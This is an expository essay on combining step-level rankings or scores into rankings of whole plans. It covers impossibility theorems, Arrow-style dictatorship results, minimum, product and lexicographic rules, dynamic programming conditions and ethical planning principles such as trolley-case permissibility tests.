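Complete rankings that satisfy dominance and independence exist when there are five or fewer objects. But Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik prove that no such ranking exists for four or more objects if it may depend only on the objects' relative positions and not on their labels. With four or five objects, a ranking that satisfies both conditions must therefore treat some comparisons differently even though the objects in them stand in the same order, which makes it not very appealing.

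Another way out is to leave some sets unranked. Under one such rule, a set is at least as good as another if its best member is at least as good as the other's best and its worst is at least as good as the other's worst. This rule is transitive and satisfies both dominance and independence for any number of objects. But it cannot compare {2} with {1, 3}, or any safe option with a gamble that could turn out better or worse. Six objects form 63 non-empty sets and 1,953 pairs of sets. The rule leaves 396 of those pairs unranked and ties another 198, so it gives no strict preference in about 30 percent of cases. Those cases include the choices between caution and risk for which people most want guidance. With at least four objects, this is also the only transitive rule that satisfies both conditions and does not depend on how the objects are labelled.

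A designer may not need to rank every set, since many combinations never occur as plans. Maly reports that with six objects, dropping just the set {1, 2} is enough to avoid the contradiction. But dropping a set that contains both 1 and 6 does not help, because the proof of the contradiction never uses such a set. The contradiction never arises in families where no two sets overlap.

Checking whether a given family is safe can be very hard. Maly proves the following about complete rankings that satisfy dominance and independence:

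| Question about a family of sets | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does a ranking exist for one given order of the objects? | NP-complete |
| Does one exist for every possible order of the objects? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does one exist for one given order, if a compact description replaces the list of sets? | NEXP-complete |

NP-complete problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case, and computer scientists believe that Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. The second row applies to a designer who must fix the available plans before anyone has ranked the steps. The third row covers families that come from rules such as "never release before testing", and any method for checking them takes exponential time in the worst case. These results concern worst cases, so a short list of plans may still be easy to check. If incomplete rankings are acceptable, no check is needed, because the best-and-worst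 rule works for every family.

We can also weaken one of the conditions. Under the *leximin* rule, we compare the worst members of two sets, remove them if they are the same, compare the next worst, and so on. If one set runs out first, the other is better. The rule gives a complete ranking and satisfies dominance, but it satisfies independence only in special cases, such as when the new object is worse than everything in both sets. It ranks {2, 3} above {2}, but after adding 5 to both it ranks {2, 5} above {2, 3, 5}. A cautious decision-maker may well accept this reversal.

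Geist and Endriss used a computer to explore such trade-offs systematically. They first proved that for conditions of a certain logical form, an impossibility for a small number of objects carries over to every larger number. They could then translate each small case into propositional logic and use a program to check whether all the formulas can be true together. They took 20 conditions from the literature and tested the roughly one million combinations for up to eight objects. They found 84 minimal impossibility theorems, meaning that if we drop any one condition from a theorem, the remaining conditions can be satisfied together.

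One of the 84 concerned four conditions, including independence, that economists had published as consistent. In 2000, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu argued that these conditions single out the rule that compares worst members first and uses best members to break ties. The 2001 survey repeated the claim. Ricardo Arlegi corrected it in 2003, showing that the rule violates independence. It ranks {3} above {2, 4}, but after 1 is added to both, it ranks {1, 2, 4} above {1, 3}. The computer search then proved that no complete ranking satisfies all four conditions once there are enough objects. Specialists had overlooked this for years, so a designer's few reasonable principles for ranking plans may also be inconsistent.

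### Steps as voters

In most plans the steps come in a fixed order, such as design, build and test, so we can compare each step of one plan with the corresponding step of another. The problem then resembles an election, with the steps as voters and the plans as candidates. The simplest rule is to prefer the plan that is better on most steps.

Take three plans with three steps each, where 3 is the best rank at each step:

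| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

P beats Q on steps 1 and 3, Q beats R on steps 1 and 2, and R beats P on steps 2 and 3. The rule therefore ranks P above Q, Q above R and R above P, which is a cycle. An agent that keeps switching to whichever plan the rule ranks higher will never stop. If the ranks at each step are random, three such plans form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 percent.

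Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give an example with the same pattern, using three equally probable states of the world instead of steps. If the steps have different weights, the cycle remains as long as each step has less than half of the total weight, because P beats Q on every step except the second, Q beats R on every step except the third, and R beats P on every step except the first. If one step has more than half, there is no cycle, but that step alone decides every comparison between plans that differ on it.

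### Why one step ends up deciding

The choice between cycles and a single decisive step is not peculiar to majority rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general theorem about voting. Earlier writers had studied particular voting procedures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, Arrow instead listed properties that a procedure might need and asked which procedures have them. For plans with a fixed number of steps and at least three options at each, the conditions are:

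- The result is a complete ranking, so it never contains a cycle.
- The rule works for every combination of ranks.
- If one plan is better at every step, it ranks higher.
- The comparison of two plans depends only on which of them is better, or whether they tie, at each step.

The last condition expresses the idea that ranks are all we have. Fargier and Perny use this condition, which is slightly stronger than Arrow's version because it also requires the same verdict for any two comparisons with the same pattern. Under these conditions, one step always dictates, meaning that a plan that is better at that step ranks higher whatever happens at the others.

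The proof uses the cycle again. Call a group of steps *decisive* if a plan that is better at every step in the group and worse at every other step ranks higher. All the steps together are decisive, by the third condition. Now take the smallest decisive group and suppose that it contains more than one step. Pick one step from it and consider three plans with these ranks:

| Plan | Chosen step | Rest of the group | Steps outside the group |
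|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 2 |

P is better than Q at exactly the steps in the decisive group, so P ranks above Q. R is better than Q only at the group's steps other than the chosen one, which are too few to be decisive, so R does not rank above Q. P therefore ranks above R. But P is better than R only at the chosen step, so that step is decisive by itself, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest decisive group has more than one step.

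We must still show that this step determines the ranking even when the other steps are divided. Suppose P is better than R at the decisive step. Because only the pattern of ranks matters, we can choose ranks that allow a plan Q that lies between P and R at the decisive step and is better than both at every other step. P ranks above Q because the step is decisive, and Q ranks above R because it is better at every step, so P ranks above R.

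Plott, Little and Parks (1975), in *Individual Choice when Objects have "Ordinal" Properties*, proved a result of this kind for one person who chooses among objects with several properties. If the properties are only ordinal and the choices are transitive, one property dictates the choice. In a ten-step plan, that property would be a single step. If higher ranks are better, a plan with rank 3 at that step and rank 1 at the other nine beats a plan with rank 2 at that step and rank 3 at the other nine.

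Some current methods score a solution by its last step, which makes that step a dictator, since its score alone decides how the solution ranks. This is harmless if the score predicts whether the final answer is correct, but hard to defend if it only grades the final line.

A designer who wants to avoid a dictating step has to give up one of the four conditions. An agent that keeps generating new plans cannot rely on the current plans containing no cycle, because a new plan can create one, as R does when it is added to P and Q.

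Relaxing the demand for a complete ranking does not necessarily avoid Arrow's theorem. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) notes that the theorem still holds under a weaker requirement that allows some gaps: if P ranks above Q, then any third plan must rank below P or above Q. The proof above needs only this requirement. Fargier and Perny discuss rules that avoid a cycle by giving up even this. Under one such rule, a plan ranks strictly higher only if it is better at all of the most important steps. Strict preferences are then transitive, but ties are not. For example, if two steps are equally important, plan (3, 2) ties with (1, 3), and (1, 3) ties with (2, 1), yet (3, 2) beats (2, 1).

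The most cautious option is to rank one plan above another only if it is at least as good at every step and better at some. These rankings are hard to dispute, but they cover few pairs of plans. If two plans are equally likely to be better at each of ten steps, independently of the other steps, the chance that one of them is better at all ten is 1 in 512.

The last condition is the most promising one to drop, because a method can then use more information. In the eighteenth century, Jean Charles de Borda studied a method that amounts to adding up each candidate's ranks, with 1 for the lowest. Under this method P, Q and R all get 6 and tie. But the ranks depend on which other plans are on the list. Suppose there are only two plans, and P beats Q at two of three steps. P has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and Q has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If we add two plans that rank below both at the first two steps and between them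 at the third, P has 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and Q has 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. Neither new plan would win, but considering them makes an agent that uses this method switch from P to Q.

Ranks are sometimes enough, provided they can be compared across steps and a plan is only as good as its weakest step. If we can say that a weak design is worse than a mediocre test, all the options at all the steps belong to one common order, and we can rank plans by their worst step. This gives a complete ranking without numbers and without the same step always deciding the order. Numerical scales with meaningful distances allow other rules too, such as adding up the scores.

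### Rankings that no sum can produce

Optional steps raise a different problem. Suppose every step is worth taking, a plan may include any of them, and their order does not matter. Dominance no longer applies, because adding any step improves a plan. Strict independence is a natural condition here. It requires that if one plan is better than another, adding the same new step to both preserves the preference. Rankings that meet this condition are easy to find, but there are far too many of them.

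Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, counted the complete rankings without ties that satisfy these conditions. Dividing out the possible relabellings of the steps leaves the number of rankings that agree with one fixed order of the steps:

| Number of steps | Rankings of plans | Rankings that fit a sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 546 | 516 |
| 6 | 169,444 | 124,187 |
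| 7 | 560,043,206 | 214,580,603 |

With three steps, the order leaves open only whether the best step is worth more than the other two together. With seven steps, people who agree completely on the order of the steps can still rank the plans in 560 million different ways. This is perhaps the clearest sense in which ranks are not enough. They are consistent, but they give very little information about how many small improvements make up for a large one.

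The last column is relevant to the additive view. In 1951 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked whether every ranking of this kind comes from a sum. He asked it about probability. If someone can say which of any two events is more likely, and the answers satisfy independence, are there always numerical probabilities that fit them? Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that a sum always exists for up to four objects, but that there are exceptions with five.

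Maclagan gives an example with steps numbered from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The full ranking of all 32 plans satisfies strict independence and includes these four preferences:

- {1, 2} is better than {4}.
- {1, 4} is better than {2, 3}.
- {2, 4} is better than {1, 5}.
- {3, 5} is better than {1, 2, 4}.

If adding up step values produced this ranking, the four better plans together would have a higher total than the four worse ones. But steps 1, 2 and 4 each appear twice in each group, and steps 3 and 5 each appear once, so the totals are equal and no step values can produce this ranking.

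Someone who reported this ranking would have no obvious reason to think anything was wrong with it. If steps 1 to 5 are worth 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22, the totals agree with the last three preferences, by 27 to 26, 30 to 29 and 38 to 37. They disagree with the first, since {4} is worth 20 and {1, 2} only 17. The ranking would fit a sum of step values if that preference were reversed, both on its own and when step 3, step 5 or both are added to each plan.

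Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, restate the exact condition that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found. A ranking of plans fits a sum of step values if and only if it contains no list of preferences like the one above, in which the same steps appear equally often on both sides. Independence between pairs of plans excludes such lists of two or three preferences but can allow lists of four or more, so it is not a sufficient test when steps are either in or out. Debreu's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the options at each step vary continuously.

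How much this matters in practice depends on the number of steps. With five, it is always possible to choose values whose sums never put the worse of two plans ahead, although they may produce a tie. In Maclagan's example, values of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 achieve this, and all four of the troublesome preferences become ties. With six or more steps, as Edelman and colleagues note, no such values exist for some rankings.

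## The view that steps should be combined by another rule

Numerical step scores can be added, but for some plans the sum measures the wrong thing. A proof with nineteen sound lines and one false line does not prove its conclusion. People who hold this view therefore choose a rule that fits what the scores measure. The main candidates are the minimum, the product and *lexicographic* rules. A lexicographic rule compares plans on the most serious value first and uses other values only to break ties.

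### What each rule assumes

Taking the minimum of the step values is the right rule when the lowest-valued step limits the whole plan. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of routing data through a network, where the link with the least bandwidth limits the whole path.

In a proof, a step score is more naturally the probability that the step is correct, and what matters is the chance that all steps are correct. This chance depends on how errors go together. If the probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ, it lies between two limits:

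1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ chance that all steps are correct ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper limit holds because a proof cannot be more likely to be correct than its weakest step. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one error is never more than the separate chances added up. Take proof X with three steps at 0.9 and proof Y with steps at 0.8, 1 and 1:

| How errors occur | Rule that gives the exact chance | X | Y |
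|---|---|---|---|
| Together, as far as possible | Minimum | **0.9** | 0.8 |
| Independently | Product | 0.729 | **0.8** |
| Never two at once | 1 minus the sum of the error chances | 0.7 | **0.8** |

The minimum ranks the proofs wrongly if X's three lines use unrelated arguments, because each line then adds its own risk of error and Y is the safer proof. The product ranks them wrongly if X's three lines are all correct whenever one shared lemma is. X then succeeds with probability 0.9, but its product is 0.729, which is below Y's. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is exactly the chance that the whole proof is correct, whether or not the steps are independent.

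Ren and Xie (2026) call the corresponding goal "all-success" in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. Each step scores 1 or 0, and the expected product is the probability that every step succeeds. A partly successful plan therefore scores 0, which is reasonable for a proof but not for a list of errands. Both the product and the minimum also penalize a false start that the solver later corrects.

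The minimum depends only on a plan's worst step. The leximin rule avoids this by comparing the next-worst steps when the worst ones tie. For plans with the same number of steps, it gives a complete and separable ranking. But if scores vary continuously, no sum of step values can reproduce that ranking, because the ranking is not continuous. Plan (0.5, 0.9) beats (0.5, 0.8), but it loses if its first score drops even slightly.

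Lexicographic rules usually have the same discontinuity. They apply when each plan has several scores, such as safety and speed. If safety comes first, no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. This misleads when the safety scores are rough estimates. If the estimated accident risks of two plans are 0.00100 and 0.00101, estimation error may well determine the choice, even if the plan with the lower figure takes twice as long.

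### Products, logarithms and gambles

For positive scores, the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so multiplying the steps' probabilities of success ranks fixed plans in the same order as adding the logarithms of those probabilities, even when the plans differ in length. Someone who holds the additive view can therefore accept the product and use logarithms as step values. This also sets the zero point, since a step that is certain to succeed has a value of log 1 = 0 and any less certain step lowers the plan's total.

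The two rules can disagree when the scores are uncertain. Suppose a careful plan has two steps that each succeed with probability 0.6. A bold plan depends on an untested tool that is equally likely to work or fail. Each of the bold plan's two steps succeeds with probability 0.9 if the tool works and 0.1 if it doesn't.

| | Careful plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Product if the tool works | 0.36 | 0.81 |
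| Product if it doesn't | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Expected product | 0.36 | **0.41** |
| Expected sum of natural logarithms | **−1.02** | −2.41 |

The bold plan has the higher expected product, but the careful plan has the higher expected sum of logarithms. A fall in the product from 0.36 to 0.01 lowers its logarithm by 3.58, while a rise from 0.36 to 0.81 increases it by only 0.81.

If the aim is to complete the plan, the expected product is the right measure, because 0.41 is the bold plan's overall chance of success. Logarithms are more suitable when the scores are growth factors, as for an investor who reinvests everything each year and cares about average growth. But any chance of a step scoring 0, however small, makes the expected sum of logarithms minus infinity.

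### Which rules allow backward calculation

One argument for sums was that an agent can find the best plan by working backwards from the last step. Denardo (1966), in *Elements of sequential decision processes*, showed that this method works for a much wider class of rules. The main condition is *monotonicity*, which means that a better return from later states must never lower the return from the present one. A single policy is then best from every state. If results are certain, the sum, the minimum and the product of non-negative scores meet this condition. The mean does not meet it when plans differ in length.

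L. G. Mitten went further in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974), replacing the numerical objective with preference relations and giving conditions under which working backwards still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten had in mind problems such as public projects, where a simple cost-benefit figure is inadequate. At each stage, a computer presents the alternatives and the decision-maker picks the best. In *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (1975), Sobel extended the approach to plans without a last step and showed that an optimal policy exists if and only if some *stationary* policy, which uses the same rule at every step, is optimal.

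These results are consistent with the theorems showing that rankings of single steps are not enough to rank whole plans coherently. Mitten's decision-maker compares ways of continuing from a state, which gives much more information than ranking single steps.

Monotonicity is also easy to violate. *Analysis of a Preference Order Assembly Line Problem* shows that a published procedure for dividing work along an assembly line does not meet the condition in general, so its solutions may not be optimal. Henig (1994) criticizes more broadly the use of several attributes to choose a path. Suppose a traveller wants to keep the larger of two totals low, hours and hundreds of dollars. From a junction, one route takes 3 hours and costs $100, and another takes 1 hour and costs $400. The 3-hour route is better for a traveller starting there, because its larger total is 3 rather than 4. But for a traveller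 who has already spent 5 hours and no money, the larger totals are 8 and 6, so the 1-hour route is better. Henig argues that under common conditions, working backwards is valid if and only if a linear function of the attributes represents the preferences. This supports the additive view for trade-offs between attributes, but it is not an argument against taking the minimum or the product of a single score.

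*Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming*, a doctoral thesis, also concludes that the conditions that guarantee monotonicity are fairly restrictive in practice. It proposes using a separate preference relation at each state.

When results are uncertain, the rule must meet another requirement. At each stage of a backward calculation, the agent replaces everything that may follow with its expected value v. Ren and Xie note that this is correct for every probability distribution only if the rule has the form a·v + b, where a and b depend only on the current step. The sum (score + v) and the product (score × v) have this form, but the minimum does not, so averaging first can change its result.

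Nägele and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step example. The first step pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The aim is to maximize the expected minimum of the two payments:

| First payment | Expected minimum, safe action | Expected minimum, risky action |
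|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **0.7** |
| −1 | **−1** | −1.1 |

An agent that remembers the first payment can choose the better action each time and get −0.15 on average. Without that memory, it does best by always taking the risky action, which gets −0.2. An earlier method that ignored the first payment chose the safe action and got −0.5.

The remedy is to add the lowest score so far, h, to the state. The first step earns its own score as a reward, and each later step with score r earns min(0, r − h). For scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.8, 0, −0.3 and 0, which add up to the minimum, 0.5. Standard methods for maximizing expected sums then apply. The same approach works for other rules if the state stores different information. *To the Max* (2024) uses the highest reward so far for a rule based on the maximum, and the mean needs the running total and the number of steps. *AETDICE*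 (2026) confirms that such memory is unnecessary when the rule is linear.

With enough memory, any rule can become a sum in this way, but a step's reward then depends on what came before. A step that scores 0.5 gets a reward of −0.3 if the lowest score so far is 0.8, but 0 if the lowest is 0.4. In the worst case, the agent has to remember every earlier score, so the state grows with the length of the plan.

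The choice of rule can make a practical difference. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft without letting it go too fast. Agents that lost points for their maximum speed found better trade-offs between top speed and the usual landing score than agents that lost points for the sum of their squared speeds. In an investment task, agents that directly maximized the ratio of average gain to volatility reached a ratio of 13.33 in training, against 10.51 for agents that used an additive approximation, but they did no better on later years (0.51 against 0.53).

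### Lexicographic decision processes

A best policy can exist even when no sum of rewards expresses the goal. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, prove this for plans with a last step. The ranking of lotteries over trajectories must be complete, transitive and *consistent*, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, mixing both with the same share of C never ranks A's mixture above B's. An agent can then find a best policy by comparing actions one step at a time, although it may need to remember the whole history.

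Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee a policy that is best at every time. Suppose pressing a button is good if a signal is sure to appear, and bad otherwise. Before the signal, the best policy is never to press. Once the signal has appeared, pressing is better, so no policy is best at both times.

One goal that meets the conditions is to avoid unacceptable risk. Any plan with a chance of disaster ranks below every plan without one, and the risky plans rank by that chance alone. No sum of rewards can express this goal, because it violates continuity. If plans A and B are both safe and A is better, no mixture of A and disaster is exactly as good as B.

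Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what follows if we drop continuity and keep the other axioms of expected utility. They build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that utilities then become lists of numbers. To compare two lists, we look at the first entry, then the second if the first entries tie, and so on. When the authors add the memorylessness condition from the additive theorems, the result closely resembles the formula for Markov rewards:

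u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h)

Here u and r are lists, and the matrix Γ(t) replaces the discount. The matrix can rescale each value and let more important values affect less important ones, but never the reverse. It is zero if the step ends the plan.

Their main application has a single outcome that is infinitely bad, such as a critical safety failure. Under their *Safety First* axiom, any chance of this outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Two numbers are then enough, the probability s of staying safe and the expected reward v, which counts only cases that end safely. If step t does not end the plan, then

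s(t·h) = s(h) and v(t·h) = s(h)·r(t) + γ(t)·v(h)

Suppose a shortcut earns 5 and is followed by a continuation with s = 0.9 and v = 9. Without discounting, the whole plan has s = 0.9 and v = 0.9 × 5 + 9 = 13.5. A detour earns 1 and is followed by a continuation with s = 0.95 and v = 1.9, so that plan has s = 0.95 and v = 0.95 × 1 + 1.9 = 2.85. The detour ranks first because it is safer, but the shortcut would rank first if both plans were equally safe.

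Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a finite lexicographic process has a policy that is best from every state, never randomizes and depends only on the current state. The proof assumes that every value has a discount factor below 1. In the Safety First case, the probability of safety has a factor of 1, so the theorem does not apply directly. The result of Colaço Carr and colleagues covers this case for plans with a last step.

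A lexicographic rule is not the same as a limit on risk or a penalty for it. Consider three routes:

| Route | Risk | Length | Length + 100 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the danger zone | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Along its edge | 0.02 | 11 | **13** |
| Straight through | 0.05 | 10 | 15 |

A lexicographic rule with safety first selects the route around the zone. The penalty in the last column selects the edge route, and "the shortest route with a risk of at most 0.05" selects the one straight through. A limit of zero would select the same route as the lexicographic rule here, but if every route carried some risk, none would satisfy that limit, while the lexicographic rule would still select the safest. Limits on average risk can also require a policy to randomize and can make the best policy depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this to the fact that such limits violate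 independence, which lexicographic rules satisfy.

### Ranking plans by temporal values

Some planners apply lexicographic rules without scoring any steps. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write an agent's values in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Each formula is true or false of the whole history that a plan produces. The designer sorts the formulas into levels of priority, and the planner compares plans level by level, starting with the highest priority.

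In their example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait until they do, or it can sound a loud horn.

| Value or goal, by priority | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Never do anything dangerous | Yes | Yes, unless near the operating theatre |
| 2. Never annoy anyone | Yes | No |
| 3. Reach the destination | Yes | Yes |
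| 3. Reach it without delay | No | Yes |

The robot asks, because the plans first differ at level 2. For an urgent delivery, the designer can put the goals above the value of not annoying people, and the robot then sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre it still asks, because safety remains at the top. It is also simple to explain why one plan beat another by naming the level that decided between them.

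Comparing two given plans is fast, but checking whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees. In the example, sounding the horn once violates "never annoy anyone" as completely as sounding it ten times.

There are two ways to compare plans within a level. Under *inclusion*, a plan is better only if it satisfies everything the other plan does and more. Under *counting*, the plan that satisfies more values is better. Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), describe a childcare robot whose first priority is that each of two children gets a toy. If there is only one toy, giving it to Adam and giving it to Beth are incomparable under inclusion but tied under counting. Counting always gives a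 complete ranking, but it assumes that all values on a level are equally important. The order of the levels also affects the result, since the robot keeps the toy if equality comes first.

The 2023 paper also covers plans whose results depend on other agents. A cautious robot can compare plans by the worst histories they allow, and an optimistic robot can compare them by the best. Both methods can fail to distinguish between plans. In the toy example, the children can undo whatever the robot does, so every plan has an equally bad worst case. The paper therefore defines when an agent would be to blame for violating a value, for example because it could have prevented the violation by acting differently.

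### The objection that lexicographic rules refuse all trade-offs

Lexicographic rules never accept a loss at a higher level in return for a gain at a lower one, however small the loss or large the gain. This is a serious problem when safety is a matter of probability. A robot that moves down a corridor has some chance of hitting someone, so if staying put is even slightly safer, a robot that puts safety first never delivers the blood. Exact ties between probabilities are rare, so the lower levels would hardly ever affect the choice.

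Grandi, Lorini and Parker reply that this refusal is the purpose of the rule. They rejected numerical weights because they wanted to guarantee that no number of lesser values, such as politeness, could override safety.

For values that a plan either satisfies or violates for certain, weights can give the same guarantee. With one safety value and ten politeness values, a weight of 11 for safety and 1 for each of the others ranks plans exactly as counting does. But the guarantee fails under uncertainty. A plan that is certain to be safe but satisfies no politeness value scores 11, while a plan that is safe with probability 0.95 and satisfies all ten politeness values has an expected score of 20.45. With a larger weight, the same problem arises at smaller risks. The reply is therefore strongest for violations that an agent can avoid completely, such as sounding a horn near an operating theatre,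 and much weaker for risks that no plan can eliminate. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when the aims cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

A compromise that ignores small differences in safety can create a cycle. Suppose differences in risk of up to 0.01 count as ties, and three plans have risks of 0, 0.008 and 0.016 and values of 1, 2 and 3. The second plan then beats the first and the third beats the second on value, but the first beats the third on safety because their risks differ by more than 0.01.

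A fixed threshold avoids the cycle, because all plans that meet it tie exactly on the first value. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a driver who wants the most enjoyable route across a country within a fixed budget. If the state includes the money left, a single reward can express this goal. The driver receives the trip's enjoyment value at the destination if the money lasted. According to the paper, such a reward may be hard to learn from, because no trip earns it until the agent has learned to stay within the budget. The threshold also brings back a trade-off, because whoever sets the budget has to decide how much money a more enjoyable trip is worth.

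## The view that the whole plan is judged first

Sums, products and minimums all start from scores for single steps. In the fourth view, a plan has a value of its own, and its steps are good or bad because of what they contribute to the plan.

### Organic unities

This idea has a classic source in ethics, G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore called a whole an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. In his main example, a beautiful object that nobody sees has little or no value, and mere awareness has little value either, but a person's awareness of something beautiful is among the greatest goods. Moore also suggested that adding a bad part can improve a whole, since punishing a wrongdoer can make a situation less bad even though the pain of the punishment is bad in itself.

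Pollock gives a more everyday example in *Evaluative Cognition*. Someone wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a playful friend offers to give them one if they eat a dill pickle first. The plan achieves the goal, but it is a poor plan because ice cream is much less enjoyable after a pickle.

Suppose the ice cream is worth 5 alone, the pickle 1, and the pickle followed by the ice cream 2. Moore held that a part keeps its own value wherever it occurs, so the parts are still worth 5 and 1, and the combination itself contributes −4. Pollock instead defines the value of P in a context C as

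V(P/C) = V(P & C) − V(C),

which makes the ice cream worth 2 − 1 = 1 after the pickle. The two methods agree on the value of every plan. They differ only on what the ice cream is worth within this one, which suggests that the value of the plan is the more basic fact.

Pollock goes further and argues that an agent should evaluate all its plans as one package, because a plan to buy a bicycle is worth less to someone who also plans to move onto a boat. This view is consistent, but it makes the whole that the agent must judge very large.

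### Ethical principles for plans

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) argue that judging each action in isolation rules out worthwhile sacrifices. A utilitarian who judged this way could never accept a temporary loss, even if a much larger gain depended on it. For example, they could not approve switching off a hospital ward's power for an hour to install a safer supply. The argument works against judgments of immediate effects. A utilitarian who used a value function would approve the switch-off, but only because the function takes the rest of the plan into account.

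In Lindner and colleagues' system, a designer assigns a moral value to each action and each fact, and a plan's utility is the total value of the facts that hold at the end. If something that happens partway through matters, the designer must add a fact that records it. Lindner and colleagues extend six ethical principles from actions to plans and test them on two well-known dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path, which kills him.

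| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | no reachable final state is better | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would never remove a harm that holds at the end | No | No |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan would avoid a harm that holds at the end | No | No |
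| No harm as a means | the goal does not depend on a harm that holds at the end | Yes | No |
| Double effect | it passes the first and fifth tests, its goals include something good and nothing bad, and its final utility is positive | Yes | No |

Doing nothing passes the do-no-harm test because nothing in the plan causes the five deaths. It violates Asimov's law, so neither dilemma has a permissible plan under that law.

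Only the deontological principle still works action by action, since a plan passes if each of its actions does. The other principles require checking the whole plan. Suppose a plan first removes a harm that existed at the start and later brings it back. Leaving out both actions leaves the final harm in place, but leaving out only the second prevents it, so the plan fails the do-no-harm test. The same problem arises with means. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, removing either one leaves the room lit, and only removing both shows that the light was needed. A checker may therefore have to consider every combination of actions, and a plan of 20 actions has about a million combinations.

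How hard it is to check a plan depends on the principle. Checking the deontological principle takes time proportional to the length of the plan. Checking do-no-harm, no-harm-as-a-means or double effect is co-NP-complete, so a counterexample can be verified quickly, but no known method can quickly rule out all counterexamples in every case. Checking the utilitarian or Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, because the checker must also consider what other plans could achieve. All six principles only divide plans into permissible and impermissible, so an agent with several permissible plans needs another way to rank them.

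Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that this approach assumes every action has one known result. Their planner allows for uncertainty with a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome, the planner checks whether the decision would seem acceptable in hindsight, given what was known at the time. An outcome counts against a decision if it violates a moral theory and another decision would have been less likely to violate that theory. The planner favors the decision with the lowest probability of such outcomes.

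Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and must either wait two hours for a delivery or take a neighbour's supply. If he waits, he has a 40 percent chance of surviving each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 16 percent. Judging the first hour alone would make waiting look safer than it is. But the planner still treats moral worth as adding up from one stage to the next, so it keeps part of the additive view.

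### Acceptable steps that make a bad plan

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) introduced a person who accepts a payment for each imperceptible increase in an electric current and ends up in agony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. For example, one more bite of food gives pleasure and makes no visible difference to a person's figure, but a great many bites together make a visible difference.

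One response is that some of the step judgments are wrong. The blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) argues that two settings can differ in painfulness even if nobody can tell them apart. If every setting felt exactly like the next, setting 0 would feel exactly like setting 1000. Suppose each payment adds 1 to the total and the pain at setting n subtracts 0.002n². The best setting is then 250, where the total is 125. Moving to setting 251 loses only 0.002, far too little to notice, but by setting 1000 the total has fallen to −1000. On this account, the self-torturer faces ordinary uncertainty about which setting is best.

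A commenter on the post objected that this changes the subject, because Quinn's man does prefer each higher setting and the puzzle is how he should act on the preferences he has. The post's author replied that such preferences cannot reflect what is good for him, so he should revise them.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a way to detect the hidden differences in pain between settings. The self-torturer could try the settings many times in different orders and describe each one. If he calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent of the time, he has evidence that the second hurts more.

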